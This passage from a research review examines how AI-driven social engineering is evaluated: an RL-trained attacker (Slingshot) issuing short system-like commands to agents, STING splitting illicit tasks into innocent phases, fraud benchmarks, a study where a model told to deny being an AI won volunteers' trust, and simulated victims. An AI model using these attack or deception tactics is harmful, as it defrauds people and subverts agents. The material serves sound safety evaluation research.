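The first term is 1 if the environment confirms the forbidden action or the leak, and 0 otherwise. The second is a judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how coherent the attack is. Each remaining term is a penalty, equal to 1 when it doesn't apply. The penalties multiply the reward by 0.4 if the target ends the conversation, by 0.5 if the judge finds a refusal, and by as little as 0.1 if the attack is gibberish.

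Suppose Slingshot gets a refund from the shop after one refusal, and the judge gives the attack 0.6 for coherence. The refund adds 1 and the refusal halves the total, so the reward is (1 + 0.6) × 0.5, or 0.8. An attack that never gets the refund but meets no refusal and scores 0.9 for coherence would earn more, at 0.9. The largest rewards still require success, but the judge's score can affect what the attacker learns.

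Removing the coherence score from the reward lowered Slingshot's success rate from 67.0% to 58.5%, so most of its success didn't depend on that score. The judge still supplied the refusal penalty, however.

The 67.0% is an average over 100 attempts on each of 41 test tasks. Before training, the same model succeeded on 1.7% of attempts, even with instructions to deceive the target. That starting point is low partly because the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which the untrained model almost always failed. They also created many tasks by changing details in a smaller set, such as swapping a passport number for another kind of identity number, so some test tasks may closely resemble training tasks.

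Slingshot's results on other targets varied widely. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The untrained attacker received either a plain description of its goal or instructions to deceive.

| Target | Untrained, plain goal | Untrained, told to deceive | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (used in training) | 0.5 | 1.7 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1 | 9.5 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7 | 28.3 | 56.0 |
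| Llama 4 Maverick | not available | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Slingshot reached 56.0% against Gemini, but the untrained model reached 40.7% without any instructions to deceive, so much of Slingshot's success there may come from a permissive target rather than strong transfer. Against GPT-5 Nano, training made the attacker worse, and the target refused 99% of the time. None of these targets is current, so the rates are weak evidence about today's agents.

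Slingshot learned to issue short, forceful commands that resemble system instructions, rather than the elaborate social engineering the researchers expected. Its training allowed at most three messages of 64 tokens each, which left little room for anything else. But the one-turn version described earlier kept its messages just as short, even though it could write much longer ones. Without the gibberish penalty, messages often grew to the full 1,024 tokens, mainly by repeating the same demand.

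Slingshot earned no reward for behaving like a human fraudster, so it had no reason to build trust if a command worked. The target's instructions also stated that it couldn't ask for verification. An invented identity is less useful when the target can't check who is asking.

Persuasion might be more useful against a different defender. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a search by Zhang and Yang in which attacking and defending agents improved against each other. The attacks progressed from direct requests to multi-turn impersonation and forged consent. This is consistent with attackers turning to social engineering once simpler methods stop working, though the setup differs too much from Slingshot's to isolate the cause.

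### Dividing an illicit task into innocent requests

Talokar and colleagues developed STING, an attacker that tests whether an agent will help its own user do something illegal. STING has to mislead the agent about the purpose of the work, even though the agent isn't the victim of a fraud.

One model invents a respectable identity for the user and divides the task into phases. Another plays the user and works through the phases in order. After each reply, one judge checks for a refusal and a second decides whether the phase is complete. The attacker uses their explanations to revise its next message. In the shop, the attacker, posing as a trainee, might first ask how staff check vouchers, then ask what a voucher record contains, and finally request a complete sample record that includes the code word.

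Talokar and colleagues tested STING on tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent requests. AgentHarm scores an agent mostly by its tool use, including whether it called the right tools in the right order. The figures are average scores out of 100.

| Target | One direct request | STING, up to five plans | STING, up to ten plans | X-Teaming, up to five plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 27.0 |
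| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 2.2 |

With ten plans, STING roughly doubled the scores of three targets compared with a direct request. But STING keeps the best score from all its plans, while the direct request gets only one attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra tries. The comparison with X-Teaming is more even, because both attackers can use five plans. X-Teaming was designed to make chatbots produce harmful text, and its low scores suggest that skill at this doesn't carry over easily to making agents act.

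STING counts an attack as successful when its judge marks every phase complete. This result usually agrees with the AgentHarm score, but not always. When the attacker knew the names of GPT-5.1's tools, the AgentHarm score rose from 31.4 to 36.7, while STING's success rate fell from 49.8% to 38.6%. Some of this may be chance, but Talokar and colleagues also found that agents sometimes completed a phase from their own knowledge without using a tool. The judge counts such a phase as complete, but AgentHarm gives it little credit.

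STING measures time to failure in plans, not turns, so it doesn't show how long a false identity takes to become convincing. An agent that gives in on the second turn of the first plan gets the same time to failure as one that resists until the tenth turn of that plan.

STING's attacker keeps one identity throughout a plan and builds its later requests on earlier answers, which gives it more continuity than Slingshot. It relies mainly on hiding the purpose of the task and less on gaining the agent's trust. Human annotators mostly agreed with the judges' decisions, but they didn't assess whether the conversations resembled those of real criminals.

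### How realistic the tactics are

SEA has the best claim to realism. Its designers based the tasks on documented fraud cases, consulted anti-fraud specialists, and spent about an hour on each task. For the later benchmark, He, Zheng and colleagues drew on cases from the US Federal Trade Commission and from police in Hong Kong and Singapore. These checks apply to the scenarios, and neither benchmark reports testing whether the attacking model's messages resemble a real fraudster's. Two doctoral students labelled 100 SEA conversations, but only to check when agents recognised an attack and how often they claimed to have taken actions they hadn't.

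Automated attacks may not need to resemble ordinary fraud very closely to find weaknesses. A criminal who discovers that an agent obeys a short command has no reason to spend 30 turns impersonating a relative. According to EPFL's *How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules*, Meta admitted in June that attackers had used simple social engineering to make its AI support assistant give them access to Instagram accounts. Realism matters more for estimating how often an agent would fail in practice, because that depends on what criminals try.

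Attacker refusals are a problem here too. Pai and Xian avoided using heavily safety-trained models such as Claude Fable 5 as callers because those models often refused the role. They used GPT-5.4 Nano instead and manually checked that it carried out the planned attacks. SEA's instructions to the attacker state that it is taking part in a safety test and that its conversation partner is not a real person.

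### The missing comparison with human testers

None of the papers on SEA, Multimodal-SEA, Slingshot, STING or FraudBench reports human testers attacking the same agents in the same scenarios. It is therefore unknown whether a skilled con artist would get more out of these agents or succeed where the automated attacker fails.

Nasr and colleagues' prompt-injection contest is a close comparison for Slingshot because its challenges used AgentDojo, the simulated environment that Slingshot's tasks are based on. Contestants wrote one text at a time and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. They had more information than Slingshot but didn't hold a conversation with the agent, so the contest doesn't measure how well people manipulate an agent over many turns.

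SEA offers some evidence about how well models plan attacks. He, Han and colleagues asked three models to write attack tasks and compared these with the human-written ones. Against Qwen3-8B, attacks succeeded 84.3% of the time with human-written tasks and at most 31.3% with model-written ones. The models' plans often asked for unrealistic sums straight away or referred to details that weren't in the user's profile. But the models received only the area of life and the difficulty level, so some of these mistakes may reflect missing information rather than poor planning.

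Model-written attacks can also improve with feedback. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote 48 training tasks and repeatedly revised them based on Qwen3-8B's responses, while Qwen3-8B learned to resist. This training cut the success rate of the human-written Chinese attacks from 84.3% to 38.8%, and Qwen3-8B still completed 87.5% of honest requests. None of the human-written attacks appeared in training, so the model-written tasks must have captured something useful about them.

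It would be fairly easy to compare human testers directly with GPT-5.4 in SEA. The testers could receive the same facts about the user, message the agent through the same channels and have the same number of turns, and both could be scored from the environment's logs. Some testers could follow the existing plans while others wrote their own, which would separate skill in conversation from skill in planning. The test wouldn't require anyone to deceive a real person, since the target is an agent with simulated money.

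## Can a simulated victim replace a human participant?

Testing whether a model can manipulate people is much harder than testing attacks on an agent with simulated money, because people have something real to lose. In the reversed shop example, a realistic test would require deceiving the new employee who knows the code word. Some researchers have run mild versions of such tests with volunteers. Others use a simulated victim so nobody has to be deceived.

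### A week of conversation with a disguised model

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studies romance-baiting scams, in which fraudsters build an emotional relationship by text message over weeks or months and then steer the victim into a fake investment. Criminal groups run these scams largely with forced labour. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and gaining their trust. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could build that trust.

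In one study, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was a language model, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, instructed to deny being an AI. Software delayed its replies, split them into short messages and added typing errors. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks but kept the conversations platonic.

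On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human partner 18%. The volunteers also reported more trust in the model overall (p = 0.007), and the difference was clearest for emotional trust. The difference wasn't statistically significant on two narrower scales, reliability and trust in online conversation.

The difference in compliance is less certain than it looks from the percentages, because only about ten people complied with the model and four with the human partner. Gressel and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. Because every volunteer received both requests, the test would be based on those who complied with only one partner. The difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who complied with the human partner also complied with the model. If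 nobody complied with both, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 18% of the time.

The requests weren't identical either. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity app, each with its own pretext. The model had prepared for its request two days earlier by mentioning that it was helping a friend improve the app. Some of the difference may come from the app or the story.

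Gressel and colleagues recruited the human partners from a university and gave them six hours of training, but they don't report how many partners there were. If only two or three people played the role, the study mostly compares the model with those individuals. None of them had practiced for months, as a professional scammer would have. The model also seems to have been a more engaging partner, since volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

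The sample came mainly from a university community and its networks, and 10 of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew, reportedly because of the time involved or a lack of interest. Real fraudsters lose people for the same reasons, and counting everyone who withdrew as refusing would lower the compliance rates to about 31% and 13%. The remaining volunteers had reason to trust both partners, who introduced themselves as part of the study team, and installing an app for someone on a university study team is very different from sending savings to a stranger.

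An ethics board approved the deception on the grounds that the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging and that telling volunteers about the model would have defeated the study's purpose. The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress, monitored the chats for worrying keywords and read them twice a day. They had rules for stopping a conversation and referring someone to counselling. Afterwards, they told the volunteers the truth and offered to delete their data. They recorded no cases of distress.

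### Persuasion by AI and by experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion without a false friendship in a much larger set of experiments, and analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

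The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The figures below are in points on the 100-point scale, measured against a control conversation on an unrelated topic.

| Human persuaders | Change in participants' views | AI's lead over them |
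|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Much of the AI's lead came from writing long messages quickly. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the models to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. They also coached the debaters, who could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The limited AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, but the unlimited AI still led the debaters by 4.1 points.

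The researchers suggest that long, fast messages work because they contain more factual claims. The limit cut these from about 37 per conversation to 12, and groups of persuaders that made more claims were generally more persuasive. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only about five per conversation and were still as persuasive as the limited AI. The experiment also changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more.

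In the romance-scam study, the model won more trust even though its instructions called for messages of only 10 to 30 words and the software delayed them. The amount of information it sent is therefore unlikely to explain the result. Volunteers described the model as a good listener, and its constant attention may have mattered more than its arguments.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers came from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The canvassers could only use text, so the result doesn't show that AI would beat them on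 a doorstep.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither group had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Persuasion of this kind is only one part of fraud. A fraudster deceives victims about what they are agreeing to and profits at their expense. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had consented to take part, though they didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. They could give away at most their £1 bonus, and the charity was real. A stranger who messages someone unexpectedly also has to overcome suspicion and keep their attention, whereas these participants were paid to talk.

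The experiments could also understate what a dishonest persuader would achieve. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders made more inaccurate ones. A fraudster may therefore lose little credibility by inventing facts. The results are good evidence that AI can change people's minds by text, but they can't be used to estimate how often it could defraud people.

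### Scams between two models

Simulation avoids deceiving anyone and can produce thousands of conversations. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,648 dialogues, in English and Chinese, in which eight language models took turns as scammer and victim. The scenarios covered ten kinds of fraud described by China's Ministry of Public Security and used placeholders instead of real account numbers or links. Each dialogue had at most ten turns, and two people checked every outcome.

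The scammer succeeded in 4.1% to 5.4% of dialogues, depending on the language. The victim recognised the scam in about a third of dialogues. Another 30% to 41% ended without a clear result, after more than nine turns on average, so a longer limit might have changed many of these outcomes. The remaining dialogues, roughly a fifth to a quarter, broke down, mostly because a model's safety training interfered. Excluding them would raise the success rate to roughly 5% to 7%.

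Yuan and colleagues warn that these rates don't estimate how well scams work in the real world. The victim was always the same generic "ordinary user", with no savings and no history of loneliness or debt. The study excluded GPT models because they refused to produce scam content from the first turn. Both roles therefore went to models that would continue, so the models were a poor sample of both scammers and victims.

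The dialogues are better evidence of how language models behave in these roles than of how people do. English-language scammers, for example, relied on urgency more than Chinese-language ones (78% versus 51%). Victims often responded to pressure by delaying or trying to verify the story. Such patterns can suggest which tactics to study or help build scam-detection software, but they can't show which tactics would work on people.

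In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tried to make the simulated victims more varied. Their system, SE-VSim, gives each victim a personality based on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. An attacking model poses as a recruiter, journalist or funding agency and tries to obtain personal, financial or commercially valuable information over ten turns. The data set contains 900 attacks and 450 harmless conversations for comparison.

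Attacks succeeded more often against simulated victims who were highly agreeable or highly conscientious. Kumarage and colleagues see this as a sign of realism because earlier research links agreeableness to compliance and conscientiousness to following rules. But in their summary of the literature, they also link *low* conscientiousness to falling for phishing. If earlier studies can support either result, matching them is only weak evidence that the simulation is realistic.

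Checking a simulation against published research has a more basic problem, which is that the language model was probably trained on text saying that agreeable people find it hard to refuse requests. When told to play an agreeable person, it may act out that description. In the shop, an "agreeable" simulated employee might reveal the code word because the model associates agreeableness with giving in, whether or not a real employee would reveal it. So although SE-VSim can generate varied conversations for testing a scam detector, it can't independently confirm which people are most at risk.

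Neither simulation used human participants as victims, and the romance-scam study had no simulated victims. The three studies also used different scenarios and measures of success, so we can't use their results to judge how closely a simulated victim's compliance matches a person's.

### How closely simulated people resemble real ones

Studies of ordinary conversations provide indirect evidence. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people. Both groups used the same customer-service agent, based on GPT-5.2, for the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The researchers averaged six measures to score likeness to people from 0 to 100. The table gives results for DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator, and for separate groups of people compared with each other.

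| Measure of likeness | People | Best simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Sharing information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reacting to problems | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The first four measures compare how often people and simulators do particular things. If *h* is the human rate and *m* is the model's rate, the score for one behaviour is

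$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{2 \min(h, m)}{h + m}$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's.

Simulated customers were generally too cooperative. They tended to volunteer every detail at the start, and when something went wrong they politely tried another approach where a person might have complained. This made the agent's job easier, and it succeeded on up to 77.8% of tasks with simulators, compared with 63.6% with people. The agent succeeded less often with a few models trained specifically to imitate users than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following rather than greater realism.

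More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. In a small test on 50 tasks, telling one model how people behave made some of its behaviour more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

These findings come from customer service, and the human participants were playing a role. Someone pretending to want a refund may be more patient than a real customer. Still, the findings show that a simulated person's habits can noticeably change the result of a test.

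Simulators also miss much of the variety among people. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users who wanted help with coding or writing. They grouped conversations by the user's behaviour and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across the groups. On coding, the gap for the best simulator was about nine times the gap between two sets of real users. Most simulators behaved much like each other, so including another one often adds little variety, but combining simulators that behaved differently brought the mixture closer to real users.

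### Simulating a change of mind

Manipulation depends on changing what someone believes or is willing to do. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can simulate changes in belief. They asked 391 people in the UK to rate their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models simulated every participant, using that person's demographic details, personality scores and initial view.

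Five of the six models showed no significant average bias in either direction, but large errors in opposite directions can cancel out. GPT-5 Mini's errors averaged out to only 0.01 points, yet its prediction for an individual was off by 0.82 points on average. Even the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, was off by 0.64 points, which is a lot on a five-point scale.

The models' stated opinions changed more often than people's did, but usually by less, and the models tended to underestimate how many people held extreme views. They also couldn't predict which comments a participant would find most convincing. The correlation between their rankings and the participants' was close to zero for every model.

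These results depended on giving the models each person's real starting view. When the models had to guess it from demographic and personality information, all six failed to reproduce people's final views. Removing the demographic and personality information while keeping the real starting view made no consistent difference. This is a problem for SE-VSim, because a list of personality traits may reveal little about how someone will respond to a particular request. A simulated employee probably needs more relevant information, such as how suspicious the real employee already is and how much they care about the secret.

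Pohl and colleagues also warn that errors could accumulate over several rounds, because each change of mind becomes the starting point for the next. They call this simulation drift, but they tested only one round. Drift could be a serious problem in a simulated scam lasting weeks, especially as models' behaviour can also change during long conversations for other reasons, as it did in Salmani and Lewis's test of 51 replies.

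### Which way the errors would push

Simulated victims could be either easier or harder to manipulate than human participants, so lowering the measured rate may not correct it. This is an inference from studies of other tasks.

Simulated victims that cooperate too readily would probably make manipulation look too easy. A simulated employee who volunteers every detail, for example, might mention the code word before the attacker has made much effort to get it. Simulated victims also keep replying because their instructions require it, whereas a bored or irritated person can stop. Nearly a third of Gressel and colleagues' volunteers withdrew within a week, even though they would have been paid a small amount for finishing.

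Other differences between a simulated victim and a human participant would make manipulation look harder than it is. A language model was trained on many descriptions of scams and may recognise one faster than a tired person would. It has no real loneliness or money worries for an attacker to exploit, and its safety training may make it refuse a harmful request regardless of how a person would react.

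Frequent but small changes of mind could have either effect, depending on what the attacker asks for. Suppose researchers measure how many points an employee's trust rises during a conversation, with these invented results:

| Rise in trust | People | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% |
| One point | 10% | 40% |
| Two points or more | 20% | 10% |

If a one-point rise is enough for an employee to reveal the shop's opening promotion, 30% of people and 50% of simulated people would reveal it. If the code word takes a two-point rise, 20% of people and 10% of simulated people would reveal it. The same simulator would overestimate compliance with the minor request and underestimate compliance with the serious one.

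For fraud, the most important error could be a lack of variety among simulated victims. Gressel and colleagues' interviews describe how scammers drop people who are sceptical or have little money and concentrate on those who seem lonely or trusting, so they don't need to persuade a typical person. If one person in fifty is highly vulnerable, a simulator that produces fifty versions of a sensible, average person could leave out everyone scammers look for and give a scam success rate near zero.

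Simulated victims may be unreliable even for comparing attackers, because their errors may not affect every attacker equally. An attacker that writes long, well-organised arguments might do especially well against a language model, while one that gives people constant attention might do better against people. Pohl and colleagues found that models couldn't predict which comments people found convincing, which is a reason for caution about such rankings. Training against simulated victims would also reward an attacker for exploiting their peculiarities, much as an attacker can learn to exploit a judge.

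### What would justify leaving people out

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines when simulated participants can support conclusions about real ones. Many researchers show that a model reproduces some known human results, then use it in place of people in related studies. Hullman and colleagues consider this approach useful for exploring ideas but inadequate for confirming them.

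A model standing in for human participants may reproduce real effects but also show effects that don't exist. In a comparison with 156 psychology and management experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A simulated study of manipulation might likewise suggest that nearly every tactic works.

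Simulated answers can directly replace human ones only if two conditions hold. First, the model must not have seen the test scenarios in training, since it could then repeat known results without being able to predict new ones. This is hard to check for commercial models, whose developers usually don't publish their training data. Second, replacing the human answers must not change the quantity the researchers want to estimate. This condition can fail if the model's errors are related to whatever the study compares.

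A model can be right most of the time and still fail the second condition. Suppose a simulated employee is realistic except that it gives in slightly too often to polite requests. If one attacker is polite and another is blunt, the test will overstate the difference between them, even if the overall compliance rate is accurate. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which replacing human labels with labels that were 90% accurate biased the result by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

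A safer method, which Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration, combines a human sample with a larger simulated one. Researchers simulate the same people who took part, measure how the simulated and human results relate, and use this to adjust the estimate. One version estimates an average as

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y}_{\text{people}} - \lambda \left( \bar{f}_{\text{same people}} - \bar{f}_{\text{larger sample}} \right)$$

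where *Y* is the human result, *f* is the simulated result and λ sets how much weight the simulation gets. Suppose 200 volunteers play the shop employee in a harmless exercise and 40% reveal the code word. Simulations of the same 200 people reveal it 55% of the time, and simulations of 10,000 others from the same population reveal it 52% of the time. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 40 − (55 − 52), or 37%.

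The simulation is much too compliant, but that error appears in both simulated figures and largely cancels out. The remaining difference between the figures suggests that the 200 volunteers were slightly easier to manipulate than the wider population. If the simulation predicts individuals poorly, the method uses a smaller λ, and when λ is 0 the estimate depends only on the volunteers.

So far, the benefit has been modest. In one study of moral decisions, adding 100,000 simulated answers to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human answers. If a manipulation study gained as much, it could use about 890 participants instead of 1,000. That would save some money, but the researchers would still have to deceive nearly as many people.

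Simulation may be more useful before a human study begins, when it can reveal confusing instructions or a broken procedure without using up any volunteers. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing systems broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the systems rank the same way with people, the simulated results are more credible. For manipulation, the smaller set should include tactics that failed on simulated victims, because people might still fall for them.

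There are strong ethical reasons to replace human participants with simulated victims. A realistic test of manipulation requires deception, and people can't give fully informed consent to a deception they don't know about. Even a carefully supervised study can affect them. After learning the truth, one volunteer in Gressel and colleagues' study wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". The researchers limited the study to seven days partly to avoid stronger attachments, though real scams often last months.

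Ethical safeguards also limit what human studies can measure. Researchers screen out people in severe distress, whom scammers may target. Researchers also ask volunteers to install a harmless app or give up a small bonus, so compliance rates are weak evidence of how many people would hand over their savings. Simulation seems to offer a way around these limits, and Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers have proposed it for experiments too risky to run on people.

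Calibrating a simulated victim requires human results from the kind of situation being studied. Researchers can collect these for harmless requests and, with care, for somewhat more demanding ones, then check whether the simulation's errors stay the same as the stakes rise. But they can't ethically let a participant lose their savings. For the most damaging kinds of manipulation, any estimate from simulated victims would therefore depend on an extrapolation that no acceptable experiment could check.
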